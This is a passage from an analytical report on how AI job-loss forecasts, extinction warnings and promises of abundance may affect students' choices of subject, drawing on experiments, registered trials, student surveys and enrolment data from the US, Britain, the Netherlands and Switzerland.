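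Conlon and Patel also suggest that students care more about the chance of not getting the typical job in their field than about expected salary. This matters for job-loss forecasts, which tend to be about the typical job. "AI will replace programmers" is about the job people associate with computer science, even if plenty of computer science graduates will do other things.

### When beliefs move and choices don't

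Owen (2023), in *College major choice and beliefs about relative performance*, tested whether women avoid economics and science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) because they underestimate how well they are doing. The study followed 5,715 University of Michigan students in introductory courses in these subjects. Halfway through the autumn semester of 2019, randomly chosen students received a message with a chart of the grades in their course, their own position in it, and the typical grade of students who go on to major in STEM. Some of the stronger students also got explicit encouragement. Students in the comparison group saw only their current score.

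The message clearly changed what students believed. Men had guessed their own rank less accurately than women, and the message halved this gap. It also made women five percentage points less likely to overestimate the typical STEM major's grade. But it did not change how likely men or women were to declare a STEM major over the next five semesters. Men took 3% fewer STEM credits in the semester after the message, then returned to normal. Encouragement made no difference either.

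The results at the two universities may differ because of timing. The Ohio State students were in a programme for people who hadn't chosen a subject, whereas about 44% of Owen's students had already declared a major. Owen's information was also about the students' own marks, which most of them roughly knew, while the Ohio State figures were about working life, which students had not yet experienced. In addition, 17% of the students who were sent a message in Owen's study never opened it.

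Younger students may be easier to influence. De Koning, Dur and Fouarge (2026), in *Correcting Beliefs about Job Opportunities and Wages*, worked with 28,186 Dutch pupils in pre-vocational schools and told some of them about the job prospects and hourly wages in occupations that interested them. These pupils shifted their preferences towards occupations with better prospects. Records covering up to seven years show that they also chose, and graduated from, programmes that led to better-paid work with more openings. Conditions for influencing their choices were probably close to ideal, because the pupils got the information before choosing a course, through a career programme their schools already used.

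Information can also change people's choices in ways nobody wanted. In *Making the Implicit Explicit*, an experiment with more than 800 students at a selective American university, some students received feedback from a test of whether they unconsciously associate science with men. Afterwards, men took more STEM courses and women took fewer. A blunt warning that AI threatens programming jobs might likewise drive away hesitant students but not confident ones.

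The Dutch pupils and the Ohio State students got facts about the present, which a teacher could look up. A job-loss forecast is a disputed claim about the future, so students have more reason to discount it. But they also hear it repeatedly from people they follow, which a one-off message can't match. It's hard to say which of these differences matters more.

### The trials on AI that are under way

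Economists have started to run this kind of experiment with information about AI. They describe their plans in a public registry so that others can later check whether they reported the results they promised to look for. Three entries from 2026 are especially relevant: *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice* (Cullen 2026, with three co-investigators in Denmark, Germany and the United States), *Adapting to AI* (Chuan 2026, with three co-investigators), and *AI Information and High School Students' College Major Choices* (Huang, Mao and Shi 2026).

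| Trial | Who takes part | What they learn about AI | What the comparison group gets | How the researchers measure choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cullen | Danes over 18 who are finishing high school or left within three years; over 100,000 invitations | That exposure to AI may improve, or may worsen, job opportunities; half also see how much of the work in two fields AI can already do alone | The opposite story about jobs; no figures on the two fields | Preference between the two fields, planned applications, possibly official records |
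| Chuan | About 3,000 undergraduates at a large US state university | A ranking of occupations by AI exposure, and a chatbot that discusses it | The same occupations in alphabetical groups, and a general careers chatbot | Stated plans, then courses, majors, graduation and jobs until 2036 |
| Huang and colleagues | About 1,500 pupils in 40 Chinese high-school classrooms | How AI may affect tasks, occupations and the choice of a major | General advice on choosing a major | Intended majors, by questionnaire |

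(*AI exposure* means the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. It doesn't say whether the jobs will go.)

The registry listed all three as in development when the researchers last updated the entries, in April and June. No results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The Chinese fieldwork was due to finish in July and the Danish fieldwork in December, so a reasonable guess is that the first findings will appear in 2027.

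The Danish trial comes closest to comparing a promise with a warning, although both of its stories are about jobs. Everyone hears either the hopeful story or the gloomy one, so the researchers can measure only the difference between the two groups. If the hopeful group ends up keener on economics, the trial won't show whether the hopeful story raised interest or the gloomy one lowered it. The figures on particular fields do have a proper comparison group. In one of the researchers' examples, a student torn between gardening and economics may lean towards gardening after learning that AI can do less of a gardener's work than they thought. If the team gets access to official records, it will also see whether such students applied.

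Chuan's trial has the longest follow-up and a well-designed placebo, since both groups spend time with a chart and a chatbot. Its registry entry lists 0.072 standard deviations as the smallest effect it can detect, which looks optimistic with 1,500 students in each group. An effect of that size would reach significance only about half the time. The usual standard is an 80% chance, which requires an effect of about 0.10 standard deviations, or about three percentage points for a major that one student in ten chooses. A smaller shift could still matter to a computer science department, but the trial would probably miss it. The treatment draws partly on data from Anthropic, and its chatbot runs on Claude, so students will get some of their information about AI and jobs from the company whose chief made the best-known job-loss forecast.

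Huang and colleagues measure only intentions, straight after the reading. They also plan to record whether a pupil's intended category of major changes. A pupil who switches into computing because AI sounds exciting and one who leaves it in fear would both count as changes, so they will need their other questions, about prospects and the risk of AI taking over the work, to tell the two apart.

Lorenz and Meyer (2026), in *Career Choices under Incomplete Information*, plan to give students in Germany figures on labour demand and AI exposure and then follow them in official registers. Hertweck (2026), in *AI and Study Choice*, registered a trial in which a chatbot interviews students before giving them different kinds of information about their options. An earlier experiment by Yang, Zhu and Zhu (2025), *AI and Labour Market Expectations*, is listed in the registry as completed. In the first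 half of 2024, they introduced vocational students to tools such as ChatGPT to see whether this affected the students' career choices. The results will describe students who were introduced to much weaker AI than today's, a year before Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment seems to have given young people an extinction warning or an abundance promise and then measured their career plans. Hoes and Gilardi tested such messages, but not their effect on careers. The economists' trials are all about work and include questions about careers, but none tests these messages.

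The theories' predictions differ enough that an experiment varying what students read about AI would be worth running. To test Witte's model, an experimenter could give one group an extinction warning alone and another group the same warning with a description of work on AI safety. The promise of cures and the promise of freedom from necessary work would need separate texts, because they should have opposite effects on students' choices.

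An experiment testing how extinction warnings and promises of abundance affect students' choices would be hard to do well. Almost every student has already heard some version of these claims, so the experiment would measure the effect of hearing them once more. It would also be hard to detect the most dramatic response, leaving college. If 5% of students would drop out anyway and a warning raised this to 6%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 8,000 students in each group, more than twice as many as Chuan hopes to recruit in total.

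## What students say they have changed because of AI

Trials testing whether news about AI changes students' choices have not yet published results, but several organisations have asked students what they have already done. In October 2025, Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes education after high school, surveyed 3,801 American college students. Of these, 47% said they had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing their major because of AI, and 16% said they had changed it.

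Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* and Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* break these figures down by group. (An associate degree normally takes two years and a bachelor's degree four.)

| Group | Thought about changing at least a fair amount | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 47% | 16% |
| Men | 60% | 21% |
| Women | 38% | 12% |
| Studying for an associate degree | 56% | 19% |
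| Studying for a bachelor's degree | 42% | 13% |
| Vocational subjects | 71% | 26% |
| Technology | 70% | 25% |

The 25% for technology could reflect students who moved into the field, or from one branch of it to another, rather than students who left it. That would be the case if Gallup sorted students by what they study now, because someone who gave up programming for nursing would count under healthcare. Courtney Brown, a vice president at Lumina, says in Entrepreneur's *A Growing Number of College Students Are Switching Majors* that some students switch into tech because they see an opportunity in AI, while others leave because they fear disruption.

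Men were also more likely than women to say they had changed something because of AI, although British polling found men more positive about it. Some of the changes may therefore have been moves toward AI rather than away from it. Or the difference may only reflect that more men study technology, where AI is hardest to ignore.

Gallup's respondents came from an opt-in panel and were aged 18 to 59, so they include people retraining in mid-career. Some members of such panels answer carelessly, which distorts the figures for rare answers most. If 5% of respondents said yes to everything, a true figure of about 12% would appear as 16%.

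AI also leads some people to enroll in college. About one student in seven said preparing for AI and other new technology was an important reason for enrolling, and 12% cited concern about AI's effect on the job market. This fits the economic argument that fear of automation can encourage study as well as discourage it. But Gallup surveyed only people who had enrolled, so it missed anyone who stayed out of college because of AI.

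### British career plans and what employers report

The share who say they have changed their career plans is similar in Britain. The careers service Prospects surveyed 710 users of its website in late 2025 for *AI and Early Careers* (2026). Half were university students and around a third were at school or college. Of all respondents, 13% said they had changed their career plans because of AI, and about a third had considered it.

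Respondents who had changed their plans could give more than one reason. *AI early career fears rise, but employers focus on evolution* (Tyler, 2026) reports that 69% of them feared AI would replace the job they wanted, and 57% expected it to reshape the job. Some reasons were more hopeful, with 36% having learned AI skills that influenced their plans and 29% seeing new opportunities. Of all respondents, those who had changed direction were both the most excited and the most unhappy about AI's role in their careers.

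Only about 92 people gave these reasons, and comparisons between subgroups rest on far fewer. Times Higher Education's *Most employers have no plans to replace graduate roles with AI* (2026) reports that 40% of employed postgraduates who had changed plans did so partly because they had learned AI skills, compared with 14% of undergraduates. But the undergraduate figures for the different reasons (86%, 57%, 29% and 14%) are all rounded multiples of one-seventh, and the postgraduate figures are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so there may have been as few as seven undergraduates and 15 postgraduates.

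The rise from 10% a year earlier is also uncertain. The earlier figure comes from a different and much larger survey, of more than 4,000 students and graduates according to Prospects' *One in ten graduates change careers due to AI* (2025), so the increase could reflect differences in who answered.

Prospects mainly argues that young people are more frightened than employers' plans justify. Of the 30 employers, 53% expected entry-level hiring to hold steady over the next three years, 27% expected it to grow and 17% expected to cut it. None expected AI to fully automate any entry-level task in that time. Employers attributed changes in hiring mainly to market uncertainty, restructuring and tight budgets. Rea (2026), in *AI career anxiety is rising faster than job losses*, worries that talented people will stay out of sectors that need them, and describes public narratives that swing between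 "hype and fear". Those narratives may well cause some of the anxiety, but the published findings don't show what respondents had read or heard.

That survey covered only 30 employers, and 17% of them is five. A much larger poll of employers by King's College London was less reassuring: of the 460 that used AI, 22% said they had made roles redundant or reduced hiring specifically because of it. Most had not, so the two surveys don't contradict each other.

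Students and employers in King's poll disagreed even more about entry-level roles than about job losses in general. Among students, 62% expected AI to replace more than a quarter of entry-level roles within three years, while 26% of employers expected this in their own organisations. But the students were judging the whole job market, and an employer may know little about its competitors' plans.

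Another problem with using employers' plans to correct students' fears is that the plans described by the ISE's members cover only three years. A school-leaver who starts a three-year degree in the autumn of 2026 will look for work in 2029, after that period has ended. Even if employers are right about their hiring until then, the student can still have a reason to worry.

Students and employers agree most clearly about translation. People who had wanted to be translators or interpreters overwhelmingly moved to other sectors, and employers listed translation among the tasks most open to automation. People aiming for technology, engineering, business or finance often stayed in those sectors and planned to work more closely with AI.

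### Dutch pupils who mostly said AI made no difference

In *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?*, Alpizar-Chacon, Keuning and colleagues (2025) concluded that generative AI had a minimal effect on pupils' decisions about studying computing, which seems to conflict with the American conclusion. They surveyed 410 people in computing courses at 23 Dutch institutions, including 86 high-school pupils. They asked the pupils whether they had considered studying computer science or a related subject, and whether the rise of generative AI had changed that decision. Of the 80 pupils who answered, 79% reported no influence, 11% said AI had influenced them in favour of computing and 10% said it had influenced them against it.

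Part of the conflict comes from how people describe the numbers. In total, 21% of the Dutch pupils said AI had influenced their decision in one direction or the other, more than the 16% of American students who said they had changed major. Gallup could have reported that 84% of students had not changed their major because of AI, and the Dutch researchers could have reported that AI had swayed one pupil in five. Because the Dutch study included only 80 pupils, the true share whom AI had put off could be anywhere from about 5% to 19%.

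There are several possible reasons why the Dutch pupils seem calmer than American technology students, seven in ten of whom had thought seriously about changing. The Dutch pupils answered in spring 2025, before or just after Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs, while Gallup's students answered that October. Alpizar-Chacon and colleagues point out that the pupils had already chosen an optional computing class, that their teachers were fairly positive about AI, and that the Dutch media cover both its benefits and its harms. The pupils were also further from the job market. On average, they rated the importance of programming to their future careers at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 4.2 among students at vocational colleges.

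The surveys also asked different questions. Gallup asked students how much AI had made them think about leaving their subject, but its reported figures don't count anyone for whom AI was a reason to stay, while the Dutch researchers counted influence in both directions. Pupils who haven't yet chosen a degree have no earlier choice to change, so even a strong effect of AI might feel to them like an ordinary preference.

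The Dutch study also shows how often pupils lose interest in a subject for reasons other than AI. Of the 80 pupils, 22 (27.5%) had once considered computing but no longer did. Only eight of the 80 said AI had counted against it, so even if all eight were among the 22, at least 14 had dropped the idea for other reasons. If computing applications had fallen at these pupils' schools, an outsider could easily have blamed AI for the whole drop.

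### Moving towards AI or away from it

Josephine Timperman, a 20-year-old at Miami University in Ohio, told the Associated Press that she switched from business analytics to marketing because AI can now easily do the basic statistics and coding she was learning (Gecker and Sanders, 2026, *College students wary of the job market are changing course*). She wants to spend her degree on critical thinking and dealing with people, which she thinks AI can't replace. But she is keeping analytics as a minor and plans a one-year master's in it. In a survey she would count as having changed her major because of AI, though she has mostly changed the order of her studies.

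Marketing is not obviously safer. Among the British employers in King's survey, 56% used AI for data analysis and 38% for marketing and communications. Timperman may be right that the human side of marketing will last, but a student who switches to an "AI-proof" subject is also making her own prediction about which work will last.

Ava Lawless, who studies data science at the University of Virginia, has not switched majors but is considering studio art. Some advisers tell her that data scientists will be safe because they build the AI models, but she keeps seeing gloomy reports about jobs. "If I'm going to be unemployed, I might as well do something I love," she said. She is drawn to art because she would enjoy it, not because she thinks AI can't do it. If she would be unemployed with either degree, the higher pay in data science is no reason to stay.

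AI can also lead students to new career options. Laura Tinsley, a policing student at Sheffield Hallam University, told FE News that she had planned to become a detective. After learning how AI was changing crime, she began looking at graduate jobs in intelligence and became interested in further study of cybercrime, which she had never considered.

In the August 2026 survey by CNBC and SurveyMonkey (2026), 39% of people in education had considered changing their field of study or coursework. Among workers who had changed, or considered changing, their target industry because of AI, the most common destinations were technology, media and telecommunications (23%) and healthcare, education and social assistance (22%), compared with 12% for construction and skilled trades. Almost as many were therefore heading for work that people tend to think AI can't do as for the industry that builds it.

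If a college counted only how many students left and joined each department, moves in opposite directions would partly cancel out. A survey can detect both, but only if it includes a question about which way students moved.

### Why a stated reason is weak evidence

A survey question about how much AI has made students reconsider their major suggests AI as the cause. Most students have probably wondered about their major at some point, and most have heard that AI threatens jobs, so the question makes it easy to connect the two.

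When King's asked students to pick the main cause of the fall in entry-level vacancies from several options, only 19% chose AI, while 25% chose a weak economy. Choices of major also have several causes. WCPO's *Interactive* (2026) lists student loan costs and a cooling job market alongside AI as influences on what Americans study. A student may already want to leave an expensive course with poor job prospects, and AI may only be the final reason.

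Brown also told Gecker and Sanders that students change majors all the time, usually for many different reasons, and that she found it startling that so many now name AI. But students who are asked only about AI have no chance to name other reasons. The 16% would be easier to interpret beside the share who had changed majors for any reason.

King's asked British students to imagine choosing their first degree again, bearing in mind the growing use of AI. Some 30% would pick a different subject and 12% would skip university. The figures were similar among graduates, at 28% and 13%, though many of them chose their degrees long before ChatGPT. Much of the students' response may therefore reflect ordinary regret about a decision made at 18 rather than concern about AI.

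Answers can also depend on the options a survey gives. When SurveyMonkey (2026) polled students in May, 62% said AI had made college less worthwhile. In August only 33% said so, and 30% said it had made college more worthwhile. Students are unlikely to have changed their minds that much over one summer, particularly as the share who had considered changing their field was 39% both times. The difference is probably because the August survey let people give a neutral answer and the May one didn't. Prospects' *Early Careers Survey 2026* (2026) offered a full range of answers to 4,990 students, graduates and others early in 2026. In that survey, 35% thought AI had reduced their career opportunities, 16% thought it had increased them, 26% saw no change and 23% didn't know.

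Students may also give the less embarrassing reason. "I left because of AI" is easier to say than "I left because I was failing statistics", and a student may come to believe it. In surveys about cheating, answers can depend heavily on whose behaviour is in question. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026), in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, found that students report far more misuse of AI by their peers than by themselves. In the national sample, 8% said they copied AI's text with little editing, and 50% thought their peers did (Dartmouth, 2026). Changing major is much less embarrassing than cheating, so the distortion should be smaller, but nobody has checked these students' stated reasons against other evidence.

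In Gallup's polling, 42% of bachelor's students had thought at least a fair amount about changing their major because of AI, but many of them kept it. Gallup seems to be describing this finding when it writes in one summary that just over four in ten bachelor's students say AI has "influenced their choice of major". That wording loses the distinction between considering a change and making one.

The share of students who say they have made a change because of AI is more believable than the share who say they have considered one, because a change is an event that people can remember. The share who report a change is 16% in Gallup's survey, 13% in Prospects' and 10% in SurveyMonkey's from May. The results are roughly similar across three different samples, so some students probably have made changes with AI in mind. The number who would not have done so if they had never heard of AI is probably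 smaller.

### Fear for jobs, or fear of extinction?

None of these surveys separates fear of losing work from fear of extinction or hope of abundance. As Axios describes it, Gallup's question was about the effect AI may have "on the job market or on specific industries", so it didn't cover extinction. The reasons Tyler lists are all about work: replacement, changing roles, new skills, openings and better pay. They do separate fear from hope, but a student who hopes for a well-paid AI job isn't expecting AI to make jobs unnecessary. Chris Rea of Prospects told Times Higher Education that some people see AI as a "doomsday", but he was talking about the jobs market.

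The Dutch question was broad enough to cover motives other than fear of unemployment. The 10% who said AI had counted against an option could include pupils who rejected computing because they didn't want to help build something dangerous.

A follow-up question could list job loss, danger to humanity and a future where people don't need to work as separate reasons, but it would need a large sample. If one student in a hundred had changed major out of fear of extinction, a survey the size of Gallup's would include about 38 of them, and one the size of Prospects' would include seven.

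## What enrolment records show

Colleges and admissions bodies count how many people study or apply for each subject. These *enrolment records* show a steep fall in computing in both the United States and Britain, while total enrolment held steady or grew. Unlike polls, the records don't depend on people's memory or the wording of a question.

### Two years of falls in American computing

The National Student Clearinghouse, a nonprofit, produces the main American enrolment counts from data sent by colleges with about 97% of the country's enrolments. Its research center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows that enrolment in computer and information science in autumn 2026 was 12.4% lower than a year earlier at four-year colleges, 12.3% lower at two-year colleges and 10.4% lower among graduate students. Enrolment in health subjects rose at all three levels, including by 6.2% at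 four-year colleges. Computing enrolment had begun to fall by autumn 2025.

| Enrolment | Change in autumn 2025 | Change in autumn 2026 (preliminary) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, undergraduates at four-year colleges | −8.1% | −12.4% |
| Computing, graduate students | −14.0% | −10.4% |
| Health, undergraduates at two-year colleges | +7.7% | +4.3% |
| Health, graduate students | +2.0% | +2.0% |
| All students in all subjects | +1.0% | +0.2% |

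The two columns aren't quite comparable. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) explains that the October figures cover only colleges that reported in every year, while the final figures, due each January, account for missing colleges. The revision may move the 2026 numbers by a point or two, but it's unlikely to turn a double-digit fall into growth.

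The National Student Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026) reports about 606,000 computing undergraduates at four-year colleges in autumn 2025, down from about 660,000 a year earlier. If the preliminary 12.4% fall since then holds for the whole country, about 531,000 remain, roughly a fifth fewer than in 2024.

A fall of 12.4% in one year is steeper than it sounds, because most students in a department one autumn are still there the next. In a department with four classes of 100 students each, where nobody leaves early, the total falls by 12.4% only if about 50 new students replace the 100 who graduate. This example is simplified, and many American students choose a major only in their second year. Still, either the number of new computing students has dropped very sharply or many existing ones have left, and probably both.

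The published figures don't show how many computer science students switched to another subject. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026) reports that 85.0% of the computer science students who started a bachelor's degree in autumn 2024 returned to college for a second autumn, the lowest share among the ten biggest fields (engineering had the highest, 93.1%). That figure includes students who returned but changed subject. It has fallen by only 1.3 percentage points since the class that started in 2022, so students leaving college altogether can't explain much of the decline in computer science enrolment.

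Other technical subjects grew. Undergraduate engineering gained students at every type of college in 2025, though graduate engineering shrank by 2.2%. Biology at four-year colleges gained nearly 23,000 undergraduates. Data science and data analytics, which the federal list of subjects has included only since 2020, had nearly 80,000 students. Researchers at the National Student Clearinghouse conclude that students are still choosing technology but prefer its more practical branches, and that they seem to be matching their choices to AI and automation. The totals are consistent with that, but they don't show why students chose their subjects or follow individual students from one subject to another.

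Counts by major also miss students who study AI alongside another subject. Faith Maeba, a 21-year-old psychology student at Virginia Commonwealth University, is taking a minor in AI at her mother's suggestion because she thinks it will help her stand out, according to ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026). The Clearinghouse's table counts her only under psychology. At Northwestern University, the number of new computer science majors has begun to shrink, but the department is trying to hire three more professors because so many students from other subjects want its classes. If many students are like Maeba, interest in computing has fallen less than the number of computing majors has.

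### Fewer British computing students, more AI degrees

British figures come from UCAS, the body that handles applications to UK universities. In 2025, applications for computing degrees fell by 10% while those for degrees in AI rose by 15%, according to BCS's *AI degree applications rise 15% but mixed picture for other computing subjects* (2025). (BCS is the professional institute for computing.)

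The number of students who got a place fell less. BCS's *Demand for UK computing degrees in 2025* reports that 31,670 UK students were accepted onto computing courses, 3% fewer than in 2024 and still the second-highest number on record. But computing acceptances among 18-year-olds fell by 9%, the first drop in seven years, while acceptances for that age group across all subjects rose by 3.5%.

Acceptances for AI degrees rose by 42%, from 820 students to 1,165. The sociology of expectations predicts such growth for a field surrounded by promises, but the numbers are small. AI degrees gained 345 students while computer science lost 1,670. Universities also keep launching AI degrees, so some of the growth may reflect new courses rather than greater interest. Times Higher Education's *‘Flexibility needed’ to keep AI degrees relevant as demand soars* (2026) reports that 10,825 students were on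 AI programmes in 2024-25, up 19% in a year, counting all years of study and postgraduates.

The decline continued in 2026. UCAS (2026) recorded 13,960 fewer applications to computing by the January deadline than a year before, the largest fall of any subject group, and 33,640 more to engineering and technology, the largest rise. These figures count applications, and each applicant makes between four and five on average. Adamson reports in *Computing's pipeline problem is more nuanced than headlines suggest* that by August, acceptances in computing were down 7% while those in all subjects were up 2%.

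Adamson, who works for BCS, thinks young people are entering the field by other routes. Apprenticeship starts in digital technology rose by 17% in England in 2024-25, faster than in any other major sector, and passes in digital T-levels (technical courses for students of about 16 to 18) rose strongly in 2026. This is probably part of the explanation. But BCS exists to promote computing, and growth in apprenticeships can't show that the new apprentices would otherwise have taken a degree.

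Smart and Richards (2026) report in *What to expect for results day and Clearing 2026* that British applications to law had risen by 8.7% by the end of June 2026, those to social sciences by 9.8% and those to mathematics by 11%. All three grew faster than the number of applicants, which rose by 4.6%. Students avoiding work that AI can do might be expected to avoid law, since so much of it is reading and writing. Whatever is putting British students off computing therefore doesn't seem to apply to desk work in general.

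### Whether students avoid subjects that AI can do

Two American analyses test this across all subjects, and their results at first appear to conflict. Both rank subjects by AI exposure, the share of tasks that AI could do or speed up.

*How exposed is higher education to Artificial Intelligence?* (Light, 2026) measures exposure by how much a language model can speed up the tasks students practise in class. Light, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, collected course descriptions and class sizes from 1,019 US colleges. A program reduces each description to verb-object pairs, such as "analyze data" or "write essays", which stand for those tasks. Each pair gets an exposure score between 0 and 1. The scores come from an earlier study that rated job tasks by whether GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could at least halve the time they take, alone or with extra software.

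A subject's exposure is the average score of its tasks:

Exposure = Σ x(d)·w(d)

Here x(d) is the share of the subject's verb-object pairs that are pair d, and w(d) is that pair's score. "Analyze data" made up 1.8% of the pairs in economics courses in 2023-24. If its score were 0.8 (an invented figure), it would add 0.018 × 0.8, or about 0.014, to the exposure of economics. Statistics, data science and computer science have the highest exposure, followed by English and the social sciences. Skilled trades are near the bottom.

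Light then compares how enrolment in more and less exposed subjects changed within the same colleges. Before ChatGPT's release they moved in step. Afterwards the more exposed subjects fell behind, and by 2025-26 a subject one standard deviation more exposed than another had lost 1.5 log points of enrolment relative to it, which is about 1.5%. (A standard deviation measures the typical spread between subjects. Light compares it in one place to the gap between skilled trades and computer science and in another to the gap between sociology and computer science, so it's hard to say exactly how big a difference it is.)

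This effect is statistically significant but too small to explain the decline in computing. Computer science classes at the average college in Light's data shrank by about 4.6% in a single year, according to The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years*. On Light's estimate, even a subject two standard deviations above the average would have lost only about 3% in three years relative to an average one. So students seem to be reacting to something specific to computing. The estimate also includes English, which was losing students long before ChatGPT.

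The small effect may also be the net result of two larger, opposing effects that the data don't separate. Light points out that AI could make a subject less attractive by lowering the value of its skills, and more attractive by making its coursework easier.

Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, found that undergraduates were "flocking" towards degrees exposed to AI. They used census data from 2009 to 2019 to work out which occupations young graduates with each type of degree went into, averaged the exposure of those occupations, and sorted 39 groups of degrees into five bands by exposure. In the Clearinghouse's enrolment data, the most exposed band had 8% more students in 2025 than in 2017, despite the fall in computer science enrolment.

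The comparison starts in 2017, just over five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so an increase over the full eight years is weak evidence of how students have responded to AI. Eckhardt and Goldschlag also report the change from 2024 to 2025 alone, when the more exposed degrees did slightly worse. They call this trend statistically insignificant, which is correct at the usual 5% level, though it narrowly misses that level.

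Much of the remaining disagreement is about engineering and business, both of which gained students. Eckhardt and Goldschlag class them as highly exposed because of the jobs their graduates do, while Light places them lower because of what students do in class. A student who picks engineering therefore counts as moving towards AI in one analysis and away from it in the other. Neither measure is wrong, but a student choosing a degree has probably never seen either, and may think of engineering as a subject about bridges and machines.

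### How many students can move without the totals changing

Net shifts of a few per cent may be consistent with the 16% of American students who told Gallup and the Lumina Foundation that they had changed major because of AI, since changes in enrolment show only the difference between arrivals and departures. If 160 students leave a department of 1,000 because of AI, the change in its size depends on how many students join from other subjects for the same reason.

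| Students who leave | Students who join | Size afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0 | 840 | −16% |
| 160 | 80 | 920 | −8% |
| 160 | 145 | 985 | −1.5% |
| 160 | 160 | 1,000 | 0% |

If 160 students leave the department because of AI and 145 join because of it, 305 have changed course but the department is only 15 students smaller, a change the size of Light's estimate. If only 80 join, it shrinks by 8%, about as much as American computing did in autumn 2025. There is some reason to think students move in both directions, since some told surveyors they had changed plans because they were drawn to AI and others because they feared it.

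The example shows only that the survey and the counts could both be right. The 16% may be too high, because any self-report about motives is doubtful. Some students also move between subjects with similar exposure, such as business analytics and marketing, and these moves barely change Light's comparison. A subject can also shrink without anyone switching, if fewer new students choose it. Records that follow individual students would show how many moved, and some of the registered trials plan to use them.

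### Swiss teenagers after ChatGPT's release

The best evidence that young people reacted to AI before the supply of jobs changed comes from Switzerland. About two-thirds of Swiss pupils go into vocational training after compulsory school, usually an apprenticeship of three or four years in one of about 240 occupations. They start looking about a year before training begins and sign contracts from October or November, with a peak in spring. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when many of them were choosing an occupation.

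*This Time It's Different* (Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter, 2023) counts searches on Switzerland's national website for apprenticeship vacancies from January 2021 to June 2023. People search there to find out which firms still have places in a particular occupation, so a search shows more than idle curiosity. The economists compared searches before and after ChatGPT's release, adjusting for the month, year, day of the week, school holidays and each occupation's usual popularity.

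Searches fell by about 8% overall. They fell by about 14% for occupations that mainly involve mental work and 5% for those that mainly involve manual work. Searches for routine mental work, which includes a lot of office administration, fell by 18%. Searches fell by 15% for occupations that demand the most local language skill from apprentices and by 5% for those that demand the least. In contrast, searches fell most for occupations that demand the least mathematics. This pattern would make sense if pupils had noticed that ChatGPT was good with words and, at the time, rather bad at maths.

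The number of vacancies on the website did not change significantly, so pupils weren't simply responding to a shortage of places. Searches also showed no sign of falling in the weeks before ChatGPT's release. Swiss newspapers and broadcasters began covering ChatGPT on the day it came out, often with examples of work it could replace. Of all the records, this study therefore comes closest to showing a response to public talk. But many pupils must also have tried ChatGPT themselves, and the search data can't separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of seeing what ChatGPT could do.

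The study has no comparison group of occupations unaffected by ChatGPT. Searches for manual trades fell too, which Goller and colleagues attribute to general uncertainty about which skills would last. Something else that winter could have caused the same fall, so the gap of about nine percentage points between mental and manual work is more convincing than the overall 8% fall. The 8% estimate also depends almost entirely on how December 2022 compared with the months before it and with the previous December, because the calculation gives each calendar year its own baseline and all of 2023 came after the release.

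The final version of the paper, *This time it's different* (Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter, 2025), used several other methods and still found a strong fall in searches in the short and medium term. It also found that the number of apprenticeship contracts did not fall, but the quality of applicants did, particularly for commercial employee apprenticeships, the most common in the country. Firms evidently filled as many places as before from a weaker pool of applicants, so the number of new apprentices alone would have suggested that ChatGPT made no difference.

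The same thing could happen at universities. A course that turns away half its applicants can receive far fewer applications and still fill every seat, so enrolment tends to understate a loss of interest in selective courses. Applications are the better early sign.

In a 2024 Swiss survey of young people, commercial apprenticeships became significantly less popular for the first time in six years, but some Swiss observers doubt that AI was responsible. Martina Mousson, a political scientist at the institute that ran the survey, said in Swissinfo's *Swiss youth in vocational training seek jobs less prone to automation* that AI may have contributed but that it was still "speculative" to say so definitively. Only a quarter of respondents thought AI would reduce their own opportunities. The association for commercial employees pointed to 15 years of stable interest in such training, but its figures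 end in 2022, so they show little about ChatGPT's effect.

### Other explanations for the fall in computing

Light doesn't claim that AI caused the fall in American computing enrolment. The Next Web lists five possible causes that he thinks his data can't separate: a weaker market for junior developers, doubts about the value of the degree, weaker preparation in mathematics, demographic shifts linked to immigration, and the rise of data science. BCS gives a similar list for Britain and adds the role of big technology companies in world politics. It's possible to estimate roughly how much of the fall some of these causes could explain.

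Employers have become less willing to hire beginners. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) compared US job adverts for software developers that asked for three years' experience or less (junior) with those that asked for four or more (senior). In the year after ChatGPT's release, junior adverts fell by 14% to 15% relative to senior ones. The fall was smaller in related technical occupations, and there was none in mechanical engineering. Employers also began to ask for more experience for jobs with the same title.

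A student who left computing for mechanical engineering would therefore have read the adverts correctly. The cause of the fall in adverts is less certain. Technology firms had hired heavily after the pandemic and were already cutting back, and the shift appeared sooner than most firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot. Westby and colleagues allow for the cutbacks by comparing junior with senior posts and software with other occupations, but they accept that wider economic conditions may have played a part. Fewer adverts also don't necessarily mean fewer hires. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that the share of young computer science graduates working in computing and mathematical jobs fell by less than a percentage point between the years before the pandemic and 2023-24, although graduates who hold out for a job in their field could be unemployed for longer.

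AI's effect on young workers may differ between countries. In Norway, researchers used records of every employer and employee up to March 2025 to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations more and less exposed to AI. They found no solid evidence that AI had displaced young workers in the more exposed occupations, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026).

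A fall in international student numbers could explain part of the decline in graduate computing enrolment in the United States, but not the undergraduate decline. In autumn 2025 the number of international graduate students across all subjects fell by 5.9%, or about 10,000, while the number of international undergraduates rose by 3.2%. Graduate computing lost roughly 31,000 students that autumn. If all 10,000 missing students had been in computing, they would account for about a third of that loss, though the share could be larger if other subjects gained international students while computing lost them. In Britain, numbers also fell among home 18-year-olds, so international students can't be the whole explanation there either.

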